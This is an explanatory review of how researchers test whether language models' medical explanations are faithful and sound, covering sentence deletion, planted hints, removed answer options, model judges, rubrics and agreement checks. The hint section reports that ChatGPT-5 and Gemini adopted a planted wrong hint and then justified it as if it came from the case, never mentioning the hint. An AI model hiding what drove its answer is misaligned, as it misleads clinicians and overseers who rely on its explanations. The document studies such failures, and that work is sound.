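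However, a model that ignored every finding it cited would get the same score of zero as the careful physician, so redundancy does not show that the models were faithful.

### Deleting the model's own sentences

A related test deletes sentences from the model's chain of thought and leaves the case unchanged. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) did this with 16 models in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. On MedQA, deleting one sentence changed Claude Opus's answer 1.7% of the time and o4-mini's 24.4%.

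The paper's opening example is a man with kidney injury, mottled skin on his feet and a raised count of eosinophils (a type of white blood cell) two weeks after a heart catheterisation. Claude's diagnosis is that cholesterol crystals have blocked small arteries. The researchers report that Claude would almost always give the same diagnosis if its sentence about eosinophils were deleted. But their prompts still include the original question, which gives the eosinophil count, so the deletion removes only Claude's comment on that evidence.

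Some models depended heavily on single sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its MedQA answer after 65% of deletions. However, it answered only 42% of the questions correctly in this experiment, compared with 89% in Afolabi and colleagues' sample, so the 65% figure may reflect a problem with the set-up more than careful reasoning.

Basu and Chakraborty anticipate the objection about redundancy, but they apply their own inequality backwards. They argue that if a model has *k* separate routes to its answer, deleting a sentence should change the answer at most 1/*k* of the time. GPT-5.4 changed its answer only 0.1% of the time when it judged whether film reviews were positive, and they conclude that redundancy would require at least 1,000 routes. Under their inequality, a rate of 0.1% allows for at most 1,000 routes, and two would be enough if each could support the answer alone.

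Another of their experiments supports the redundancy explanation. They wrote short reviews with either a single clue to the reviewer's opinion or several conflicting ones, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Deleting a sentence of Claude's reasoning changed its answer 3% of the time with a single clue and 35% of the time with conflicting clues. Two of the other three models also became more dependent on single sentences, and the third model's answer already changed 100% of the time with a single clue. The researchers conclude that conflict elicits genuine reasoning. However, the models may have reasoned the same way throughout, with each clue mattering more when the evidence was balanced.

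Studies outside medicine also find that most steps are individually dispensable. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that at most 8.9% of single steps were critical in any of its tests of mathematical reasoning. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that 58% of a chain of thought was redundant on easy questions and 34% on hard ones. A figure of about 10% in medicine therefore does not by itself suggest that medical explanations are especially unfaithful.

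### Answers that change by chance

A changed answer, like an unchanged one, may prove little, because models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. In a separate experiment, Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times without altering it, and the models gave consistent answers between 73% and 96% of the time on average. If a model gives one answer nine times in ten and a second answer otherwise, two runs will disagree 18% of the time, which is close to the share of cited concepts that the researchers counted as causal.

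They also had GPT-4o-mini reword every question in three ways while keeping all the clinical details. These rewordings serve as a rough control for the deletions.

| Model | Answer changed after deleting a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
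| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

In GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, rewording changed the answer at least as often as deleting a concept did, so their scores may mostly reflect sensitivity to wording. The deletions had a clearer effect in DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma. The comparison is imperfect because rewording alters the whole text, and GPT-4o-mini may have changed a clinical detail by mistake.

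In the newborn's case, one of the three rewordings changed GPT-4o-mini's answer from DiGeorge syndrome to a different chromosomal disorder, even though the heart defect was still in the text. The changed answer after the researchers deleted the heart defect is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that the defect drove the original answer. To settle the matter, they would have to ask the question many times with and without the defect and compare how often each answer came up.

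Chance could also help explain why incorrect answers scored higher. An unsure model will probably be wrong more often and change its answer more often, whatever the researchers delete. Bolla and colleagues found that models scored lower on questions they answered more consistently (a rank correlation of −0.47). The researchers suspect that consistent answers come from stable shortcuts, but strong evidence for an answer would also lead models to give it consistently.

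### Answers that deletion appears to rescue

Afolabi and colleagues report the more surprising result that deleting findings improved the models' answers more often than it harmed them, which would mean the stated reasons did more harm than good. But this claim compares two rates with very different denominators. The damage rate is the share of deletions that made the answer wrong among cases the model initially got right, and the rescue rate is the share that made the answer right among cases it initially got wrong.

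| Model | Questions right at first | Damage rate | Rescue rate | Accuracy after deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 of 100 | 5% | 31% | 90% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 of 100 | 11% | 14% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 of 100 | 9% | 22% | 84% |

ChatGPT-5's rescue rate of 31% rests on only eight questions. Rescues therefore added about 2.5 percentage points to its accuracy (31% of 8), while damage cost it about 4.6 (5% of 92). For Claude, the gain was about 2 points and the loss about 9.5. Deleting findings thus did more harm than good in all three models, although only Claude's fall in accuracy was larger than chance would easily explain. (The paper's main text gives that fall as one point, but its own table shows eight.)

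A high rescue rate could also occur because the first answer was a near miss. When two diseases are close contenders and a model picks the wrong one, almost any change to the question may switch its answer to the other. Afolabi and colleagues call the negative balance likely evidence of unfaithfulness rather than proof, partly because the word "REDACTED" could have affected the models' answers. They also describe the effect of their single deletions as a lower bound on how much the cited findings mattered.

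### Planting a hint

Planting a hint avoids much of this uncertainty because the researchers know what they added. If the model switches to the hinted option and its explanation does not mention the hint, the explanation has left out a cause of the answer.

In another experiment on the same 100 questions, Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", where B was wrong. They asked for two to four sentences of reasoning and then an answer. A program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "based on the hint", and the researchers checked a sample of its results by hand.

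| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Gave the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint | Gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% | 39% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% | 85% |

The models answered most of these questions correctly without the hint, but changed their answers when the hint pointed to a different one. Random variation could not produce changes this large and all in one direction. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini then explained the hinted answer as if it came from the case. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a medical explanation can hide what determined the answer.

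Claude gave the wrong hinted answer about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint. When the hint was correct, the program found no mention of it by any model, even though such hints had corrected 11 of Claude's answers. The program could have missed subtler acknowledgements, so the true rates at which models mentioned hints may be somewhat higher.

Following the hint was not necessarily unreasonable, since it stated the correct answer outright and a student given the same message by an examiner might also defer to it. The explanation was unfaithful because it left out the hint. The experiment cannot show how often explanations omit what influenced the answer when nobody has planted a hint. But clinical questions often contain something similar, such as a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis. If a doctor includes such a letter, the model's agreement may not be an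 independent opinion, although an ordinary suspicion may influence a model less than the explicit answer did.

The researchers also tested a less obvious cue by giving the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, followed by a question whose correct answer was a different option. The models chose B only 1 or 2% of the time. No explanation mentioned the position of the options, but position had not biased the models towards B, so leaving it out did not make the explanations unfaithful. Gemini may have avoided B after seeing the examples, since it got 80% of the questions right when B was correct and 97% when it was not.

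### Taking away the correct option

The third kind of change is to the answer options. If the findings in a case led a model to a diagnosis, it should detect when that diagnosis is missing from the list. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each question and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68. Six models then answered the original and altered versions of these 68 questions, writing out their reasoning each time.

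| Model | Original questions | Modified questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The paper's text assigns three of these drops to different models than its table does. The table's counts are consistent, and The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* assigns the drops to the same models as the table.

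Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on the original and modified questions, because both require the same clinical reasoning. Accuracy fell least in the two models trained to reason at length. But the modified questions may be harder even for a good reasoner. A student who half remembers the right treatment can recognise it in a list, but if it is missing, she has to know enough to reject every treatment listed.

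People also do worse when "none of the above" is the correct answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 on such questions. Tam and colleagues tested 28 language models on general knowledge, and their scores fell by 30 to 50%. The drop was much smaller in mathematics, probably because a model can calculate the answer first and then see that it is not among the options.

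Unfamiliarity with the format also seems to matter. Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions of this type, and its accuracy when "none of the above" was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed, so it probably learned few new facts. But its accuracy when "none of the above" was wrong fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, so some of the gain came from choosing that option more often.

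The wording of the option also matters. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2, on difficult cases from the *JAMA* journals. GPT-5.2 chose the correct option 78.5% of the time when it was present. When the correct option was replaced, GPT-5.2 chose the replacement about half the time if it was "None of the Above", 25% of the time if it was "I don't know", and 20% of the time if it was "I need assistance". The case and the wrong options stayed the same, so the differences among the three replacements cannot come from how well the model understood the patient. They suggest that the model tends to avoid options that admit it cannot answer. *CLEAR* also did not examine how close the remaining options were to the right one, and in a question about what to do next, the second-best option may be defensible.

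Replacing the correct option therefore measures a mixture of medical knowledge, tendency to reject a whole list and dependence on seeing the right answer. That dependence bears on faithfulness. If a model would not have produced "lung cancer" without seeing it among the options, an explanation that derives the diagnosis from the patient's findings is incomplete. But Bedi and colleagues scored only the answers and did not compare the explanations, so we cannot tell from their results which explanations had this fault.

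### Why these tests cannot identify a false link

All these tests compare a model's answers with each other. None of them compares a medical claim with what happens in patients.

Suppose a researcher deleted the clubbing from the former smoker's case and MedGemma no longer chose lung cancer. After repeating the test to rule out chance, she would know that the clubbing had influenced the answer, but not whether it had done so for the reason the model gave. She would also have learned nothing about whether pulmonary fibrosis causes clubbing. The model's sentence about fibrosis is false whether or not the answer changes, and only a medical reference or someone who knows the disease can show that.

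Conversely, a reason can be medically sound even if deleting it doesn't change the answer, as with the newborn's facial features. An evaluator who treated every such reason as false would reject a lot of correct medical reasoning.

A hint can prove that an explanation left out a cause, but it doesn't test the medical claims the model made instead. These claims deserve checking, because an explanation that supports a wrong option has to include some argument for it. The physicians in Afolabi and colleagues' study rated answers to patients' questions, not these explanations, so nobody knows how many of the explanations contained false links.

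Researchers can get closer to testing whether a stated finding drove the answer by making a change that should alter the diagnosis. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* describes MamaBench, a set of 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children. The two cases in each pair differ in one clinical detail that changes the correct diagnosis. A model that gives the same answer to both has missed or misjudged that detail, and redundancy among the findings cannot justify its answer.

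This test works only if the change to the case is medically realistic. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that an explanation may be of little clinical use if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible change to the case. A model that passes the test can still explain its answer badly. For example, it could correctly change its diagnosis when a scan shows lung fibrosis but wrongly write that fibrosis does not cause clubbing.

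## Automated checks: model judges, rubrics and agreement between models

Someone who knows the medicine has to read each explanation to find its false links, and that takes a long time. Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) estimate in *CLExEval* that their team spent about 1,000 hours preparing 40 cases and scoring 400 model outputs. Farrow and colleagues spent little more than $1,100 in model fees to create and grade several thousand pairs of answers.

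Evaluators therefore use software for much of the reading. A second model may judge the explanation, with or without a rubric, or a program may check whether repeated answers agree or how long the reasoning is. Any of these checks can pass an unsound explanation or flag a sound one. A reader needs to know how often each happens, because a judge that flagged every explanation would catch every error but couldn't distinguish sound explanations from unsound ones.

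### Model judges

The cases in *CLExEval* came from published reports of rare diseases. Clinicians prepared five versions of each case. The first was the complete report, and the second left out only the name of the diagnosis. The third also left out the strongest clue, and the fourth the two strongest. The fifth removed or blurred most of what pointed to the disease. GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model, answered all 200 versions.

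Two licensed physicians and two senior medical interns scored the 400 outputs from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including the precision of the diagnosis, the quality of the differential and the clarity of the communication. Two of them scored each output, which gave 5,600 scores in total. The scorers agreed well (0.80, where 1 is perfect).

GPT-4o-mini correctly diagnosed 95% of the complete reports but 32.5% of the fifth versions. On the fifth versions, it averaged 0.45 for diagnostic precision but still 0.88 for communication. The correlation between the two scores across the outputs was only 0.48.

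The complete reports named the diagnosis, so the model could read it there, and the fifth versions may not have contained enough information for anyone to recognise a rare disease. The fall in accuracy is therefore less alarming than it looks. A clear answer also deserves a high mark for clarity even when it is wrong, but the scores confirm that a reader can't infer from good writing that a diagnosis is correct.

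In 69% of GPT-4o-mini's 86 wrong answers, the correct diagnosis appeared in the reasoning. Ajmal M. and colleagues take this as a sign that the model often had the relevant knowledge but failed to commit to the correct diagnosis. But the prompt asked for three to five possible diagnoses, so the model may just have listed the right one and ranked it too low.

The researchers then collected 142 failures, meaning outputs that the human scorers had rated 0.25 or less on one of the seven qualities. They gave these to four model judges, along with the full case, the scoring rubric and the correct diagnosis. A judge "passed" a failure by scoring it 0.75 or more.

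| Judge | Valid scores | Failures passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 138 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 142 | 126 | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 141 | 80 | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 | 47.9% |

In one case, the correct diagnosis was pyloric atresia, a blockage at the stomach's outlet, but HuatuoGPT answered duodenal atresia, a blockage just beyond the outlet. The human scorers gave this answer zero, while the automated judges gave it full marks even though their input included the correct diagnosis.

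GPT-4o-mini was much worse at catching poor reasoning than wrong diagnoses, which the overall rates don't show. It passed 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97% of the poor differential reasoning. It could compare a diagnosis with the answer it had been given, but it had no reference answer for the reasoning. Kenaston and colleagues had a similar result with cancer notes, where model judges matched the human labels on only a minority of the faulty responses.

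HuatuoGPT also scored its own outputs higher than the other judges did, 0.88 against 0.79 on average. Ajmal M. and colleagues call this self-preference, but HuatuoGPT passed every failure it scored, so it may be lenient with every model's outputs.

These judges were weak. Three have 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so their pass rates are little evidence of how the best current models would do. The test also contained only failures, so a judge that rejected every output would have scored perfectly.

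### Rubrics

A rubric should make the judge's work easier, because the judge only decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Farrow and colleagues tested whether adding a serious error to an otherwise good answer lowers its rubric score. They used questions from three collections. HealthBench contains health conversations and HealthBench Professional contains tasks from clinicians' own work, both with rubrics written by physicians. LiveMedBench contains cases from the internet, with rubrics written by a model.

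OpenAI's o3 answered the questions. Two other models decided which of 13 kinds of error could be added to each answer, and only kinds they agreed on were used. Another model, which did not see the rubric, then made a single edit, such as changing a dose or adding an unsupported diagnosis. A program checked that the edit was small, and a separate model checked that the error was present, that it could affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read naturally.

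Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80% of their judgements, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. One edit, in advice about a child's ear infection, replaced paracetamol and ibuprofen with aspirin, which can cause Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness, in children. The reviewers disagreed most about errors that lend false authority to a claim, such as an invented study cited for a correct figure.

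The researchers then scored both versions of each answer with the collection's own rubric.

| Collection | Pairs | Same score | Original scored higher | Faulty version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 57.7% | 31.1% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 76.6% | 16.1% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 89.2% | 7.0% | 3.7% |

HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question and HealthBench has more than eleven, which probably explains some of the difference. Longer rubrics produced fewer ties, but they did not separate the original version from the faulty one better overall. The extra criteria favoured the faulty version about as often as the original.

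Some kinds of error lowered the HealthBench score much more often than others. The score fell for 73% of the edits that told a patient to wait when the condition was urgent, but for only 31% of wrong diagnoses and 19% of unsupported extra diagnoses, which are the errors closest to a false symptom–condition link. It also fell for only 20% of wrong doses and 16% of wrong thresholds, though every reviewer who saw one of these errors thought it could change the patient's care.

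For two-thirds of the injected errors, none of the rubric criteria written for that question addressed the error. The share was 24% for missed urgency, which the author of a rubric can often foresee, and 88% for thresholds. Even when criteria did address a wrong diagnosis, they favoured the original answer only about 12 percentage points more often than the faulty one.

Farrow and colleagues compared GPT-4.1, which did the grading for HealthBench, with two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, on a second set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs. GPT-4.1 lowered the score for 31% of the errors, Gemini for 40% and GLM for 41%, although GLM also scored the faulty version higher in 17% of pairs. Gemini was far better with unsupported extra diagnoses. It scored the original higher more often than the faulty version by a margin of 56 percentage points, compared with two for GPT-4.1, but that comparison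 rests on 41 pairs. All three are much stronger judges than the four in *CLExEval*, yet with a fixed rubric they still failed to penalise most of the errors.

The researchers tried two remedies. They wrote 13 new criteria, one for each kind of error, and had GPT-4.1 apply them. They also had GPT-4.1 split an answer into separate claims, search the web for each one and decide whether the results supported it. They ran this second check on 380 pairs that the original rubric had scored equally.

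| Error | Caught by new criterion | Original answers it flagged | Caught by search | Same passage flagged before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 91% | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Wrong treatment | 62% | 0% | 97% | 61% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 60% | 0% | 81% | 61% |
| Wrong dose | 31% | 1% | 83% | 56% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 27% | 0% | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong threshold | 17% | 2% | 61% | 53% |

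The new criteria seem to offer a better trade-off, but they specified exactly which kinds of error the grader should look for. The best result, for invented studies, is also misleading, because the criterion seems to have detected citations more than fabrications. When the researchers replaced the invented studies with 30 real ones published after 2024, the grader flagged 29 as fabricated, sometimes because it treated their dates as being in the future. It also rejected eight of ten older real studies. The criterion's 1% false-alarm rate presumably means that few of the original answers cited a study. Another criterion, about failing to ask for more information, flagged about 45% of the original answers.

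The search caught more of the injected errors but also flagged far more unaltered passages. It flagged 78% of the injected errors and 55% of the same passages before they were altered. A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 overall and about 2 for wrong diagnoses. Some flags on unaltered passages may have been justified, because nobody had verified that o3's original answers were correct. Either way, a physician who followed up every flag would spend much of her time on passages unrelated to the injected error.

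### Scoring in pairs

Farrow and colleagues could measure what the rubrics missed because each faulty answer had a matching version without the error. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, use this kind of pairing in their score. They used four existing sets of clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese, in which a faulty note and its corrected version differ by one sentence. One note might name *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection where the other names *Haemophilus influenzae*. The model sees one note at a time and says whether it contains an error.

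both-correct rate = pairs in which the model flags only the faulty note / all pairs

A model that flags every note has a both-correct rate of zero. Its F1 would still be 0.67 on equal numbers of faulty and correct notes. F1 is a common measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right. Some models came close to flagging everything. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94% of the faulty notes and 93% of the correct ones, and its both-correct rate was 4.6%. On the largest English set, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest both-correct rates.

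Thirteen of the 15 open-weight models (3 to 70 billion parameters) had average rates below 25%. The best, Qwen 3-32B, reached 28%. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5 mini only on the largest English set, where it reached 42.3% and the best open-weight model reached 24.3%.

Zhang and Beheshti compare these figures with random guessing, because a coin tossed separately for each note would get both right in 25% of pairs. The comparison is too harsh. The coin would also get 25% of pairs exactly backwards, clearing the faulty note and flagging the correct one, while a model tends to give two nearly identical notes the same verdict. A fairer measure subtracts the backward pairs:

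share of faulty notes flagged − share of correct notes flagged = share of pairs right − share of pairs backwards

A coin flip would flag faulty and correct notes at the same rate. MedGemma-27B flagged about 61% of faulty notes and 44% of correct ones, a difference of 17 points, even though its both-correct rate was only 23%. It had some ability to tell the two apart, but far too little for anyone to rely on its verdicts. Gemma 3-4B's difference was about one point.

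The models also had to quote the evidence for each verdict. When they wrongly flagged both notes in the largest English set, they had quoted the altered sentence of the faulty note about 70% of the time. They often located the right sentence but did not distinguish the true version from the false one. They may have quoted that sentence partly because it states the diagnosis or treatment, which is an obvious thing to quote. Still, a physician might find the sentence a judge quotes more useful than its verdict.

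*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used the same kind of difference to test judges of clinical agents, which are models that look up results and place orders in a patient record. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs on simulated tasks and made 416 copies with one fault each, such as a tenfold dose, the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check. Six open-weight judges assessed the runs with different amounts of information. The table gives the results when the judges were told to check each step.

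| What the judge saw | Difference, final answer unchanged by the fault | Difference, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 point | 0 points | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 46 points | 16 points | 39% |
| Also the record's responses | 81 points | 68 points | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 81 points | 59 points | 6% |

The judges detected errors much better when they could see what the record had returned. Showing them the agent's reasoning did not improve detection overall, and it lowered detection of misreported clinical values by 18 points. One possible reason is that the reasoning repeated the wrong value in a fluent account that matched the answer, which led the judges to give less weight to the record, much as an explanation can mislead a person.

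Most of these faults are easier to catch than a false link, because a judge can find a skipped test or a misreported potassium level by comparing the run with the record.

Medical training did not produce better judges in either study that tested it. In one, MedGemma did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. In the other, *CLExEval*, the medical model HuatuoGPT was the most lenient of the four judges.

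Ordinary software did well where the rule was explicit. The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check, but the judges together with a stricter rule-based checker caught 97% of all injected faults. That figure probably overstates how well the combination works, because the stricter rules cover much the same mistakes that Ghafouri injected, and she had counted a run as correct only if it passed a rule-based check of this kind.

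### Agreement and length

Many systems ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as a sign that they are right. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested this in *Unanimously Wrong* by taking eight answers to each question from Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, all eight answers agreed on 59% of the questions, and 100 of those 746 unanimous answers were wrong (13.4%). On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions on which the model did little better than chance, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

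Eight answers from one model can all contain the same error. If the model learned in training that fibrosis does not cause clubbing, it may well write that every time. Different models are somewhat more independent, but they learn from much of the same text. When Farrow and colleagues took a majority vote among their three graders, 60% of the pairs still tied, the same share as with GPT-4.1 alone. In experiments by Bolla and colleagues, models that chose the same option often cited different concepts, so agreement on an answer does not imply agreement on the reasons.

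Wang and colleagues therefore test unanimous answers with a counter-evidence probe. The model writes search queries for evidence that could support a different answer, and the system uses them to retrieve documents from a medical library. The model then answers eight more times, given the documents and an instruction to play devil's advocate. The keep rate is the share of these eight answers that match the original. If the original answer rests on knowledge, the model should keep it, because it can explain why the challenge fails.

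The probe overturned 14.0 to 26.5% of wrong answers, depending on the experiment, compared with 3.3 to 5.5% of correct ones, so most wrong answers were unchanged. Even at the rates most favourable to the probe, it would overturn about 27 of the 100 wrong unanimous answers on MedQA, leaving 73 in place, and about 21 of the 646 correct ones.

A second check compares the conclusions of the eight rationales, assuming that answers based on a shared misconception will have reasons that do not support one another. This could catch a model that invents a new justification each time. It would miss a false link that the model repeats each time, because the repeated reasons would support one another. It could also penalise a sound answer supported by several different good reasons.

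The researchers combined the two checks into a rule for when to answer and when to refer the question to a clinician. Under this rule, the system answered about 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. The error rate on MedQA without the rule was 13.4%, so the improvement is modest given that nearly half the questions were referred to a clinician.

The length of the reasoning is even easier to measure. In the study by Moëll and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 tended to write longer reasoning when its answer was wrong. Only seven answers were wrong, so one or two unusual cases could have shaped the result. Hard questions probably produce both long reasoning and errors, in which case length mainly identifies hard questions. The study also compared right answers with wrong ones, so it does not show whether length helps detect unsound reasoning behind a right answer.

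Length can also make an automated check miss errors. Farrow and colleagues found that rubric scores were slightly less likely to fall after an injected error when the answer was long. Long reasoning is better evidence of a problem than of care, but it is weak evidence of either.

### Which checks to run first

It makes sense to first compare an explanation with something fixed, such as the patient's record. A program can look there for each stated value, dose and test result, applying the same rule every time. This removes many invented facts before anyone has to assess the medical reasoning.

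Repeated sampling can come next, to flag possible errors. If the model gives different answers to the same question, a physician should review the explanation. If it gives the same answer eight times, the explanation moves on to the next check, but the agreement doesn't count in its favor.

A model judge is most useful after that. It should have the patient's record, reasoning that physicians have written or approved for the case, and criteria that name specific facts. Even then it can make systematic mistakes. The judge in the Spanish study, for example, misread reasons that negated a negative statement. Before relying on a judge, an evaluator should test it on pairs of explanations from her own material, one sound and the other with one link falsified, and count both the faults it catches and the sound explanations it wrongly flags. Web search raises too many false alarms to run on every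 claim, but it can help check the one or two links on which the conclusion depends.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 of 1,000 explanations are unsound, and the checks together flag 60% of the unsound ones and 20% of the sound ones. A physician who read only the flagged explanations would read 280 instead of 1,000 and find 120 of the unsound ones. The other 80 would make up about 11% of the 720 unflagged explanations.

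She can discover this only by reading some of the explanations that passed. In a random sample of 100, she should find about 11 unsound ones. If she found none, she could be 95% confident that the true share was below about 3%. She also has to settle the questions the judges handled worst, such as whether an unfamiliar reason is valid and whether a true finding favours one disease over another. When one explanation will guide a patient's treatment, screening saves her little work, because she has to check the links in that explanation whether or not a judge has passed it.

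## How often unsound reasoning is found, task by task

Published rates of unsound clinical reasoning range from below 2% to above 70%. Much of this spread arises because researchers counted different things, so comparing rates from different studies rarely shows which model reasons better.

Reported rates of unsound reasoning depend heavily on whether researchers divide by all answers, correct answers or wrong answers. Researchers may also label single reasoning steps, as Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did with two small models in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*. The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, availability bias (favouring a diagnosis because it is familiar) accounted for 23% of the wrong answers from the model's quick mode and 25% of those from its slower "thinking" mode. But the thinking mode gave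 about half as many wrong answers, so the bias affected 0.7% of all its answers, compared with 1.2% for the quick mode.

Studies also differ in strictness. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) lets annotators label reasoning "uncertain" if it sounds plausible but omits an important qualification. Without that label, annotators would have to mark the same text correct or incorrect. *ClinEdge* (2026), a set of unusual cases from real patients, requires more than the right option for an answer to pass, unlike an ordinary examination.

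Physicians who apply the same criteria can disagree too, and they disagree most about reasoning. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), individual physicians' kappa was 0.64 to 0.81 when they judged whether a model had matched the right evidence to the case, but 0.48 to 0.69 when they judged whether it had applied that evidence properly.

Finally, the cases differ in difficulty, sometimes by design. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) includes only cases on which three leading models averaged less than 60%, which guarantees a high failure rate. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses hospital records sampled at random within each specialty, and three-quarters of the patients had common diseases.

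For these reasons, the table makes sense row by row but not as a ranking.

| Task and source | Models and year of study | What the rate counts | Rate | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish residency examination (Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues) | Four small open models, 2026 | Correct answers with an unsound reason for rejecting an option | 13–38% | A model |
| Image quizzes (Jin and colleagues) | GPT-4V, 2024 | Correct answers with any flaw in the explanation | 35.5% | Physicians |
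| Cancer notes (Kenaston and colleagues) | GPT-4, 2025 | All answers with a reasoning error | 19.7% | Human reviewers |
| Blood cancer cases in stages (Braitsch and colleagues) | 17 models, 2026 | All evaluations with an error from a set list | 8.8% | A model |
| Difficult gastrointestinal cases (*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*) | Three strongest of seven models, 2025 | Wrong answers caused by a misread clue | 19–55% | Physicians |
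| A common and a rare disease (*Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*) | Four Chinese models, 2026 | Errors that linked a finding to the wrong cause | 2 of 12 (common), 9 of 61 (rare) | Two researchers |
| British internal medicine examination (*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*) | GPT-5.2, 2026 | Wrong answers that went wrong through a flawed chain of reasoning | 1 of 30 (quick), 3 of 16 (thinking) | Two reviewers |
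| Hospital admission notes (Yang and colleagues) | Seven systems from early 2025, 2026 | Completely wrong diagnoses caused by a faulty inference | 100% | Physicians |
| Hard treatment decisions (Ismail and colleagues) | GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | Reasoning criteria the answer did not meet | 58–72% | Clinicians |

### Working up a case in stages

The 8.8% in the table, from Braitsch and colleagues, is the lowest rate that covers a whole study. They used 20 blood cancer cases written by a haematologist. Each case has three rounds, covering the first clinic visit, the first week on the ward, and the final pathology and genetic results. In each round, the model requests information until it commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

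Of the 32 models, 17 showed their full chain of thought. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, marked the errors in these chains. OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Google's Gemini models show only summaries of their reasoning, so the error rates do not cover them.

The judge found errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations, each covering one model's reasoning in one round of one case. The error rate was 1.7% each for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM 5, and 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. Each model had about 60 evaluations, of which roughly one was faulty for each of the top three and 16 for Qwen3. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. But one error in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, so these results can't reliably rank the best models. The judge also belonged to the same family as the two Claude models, and an author checked its judgments on only 50 evaluations.

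The most common errors were search satisficing (stopping once one plausible explanation turns up), premature closure and anchoring. Invented information was rare. The judge rated ten of the 93 errors as high severity and none as critical.

However, the list of errors included only five cognitive biases and three "process errors": invented information, claims that contradict each other, and an excessively long list of possible diagnoses. It excluded incomplete work-ups, wrong diagnoses and missed key findings because other parts of the study measured those. These exclusions matter, since only 42% of the diagnoses in the final round were fully correct. The models often named the right broad disease, such as acute myeloid leukaemia, without the genetic subtype that determines the treatment.

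The list also had no category for false medical claims, so the judge would have had no suitable label if a model had written that pulmonary fibrosis does not cause clubbing. The 8.8% therefore measures only certain kinds of faulty reasoning. The rate of false links between symptoms and conditions in the same chains of thought is unknown.

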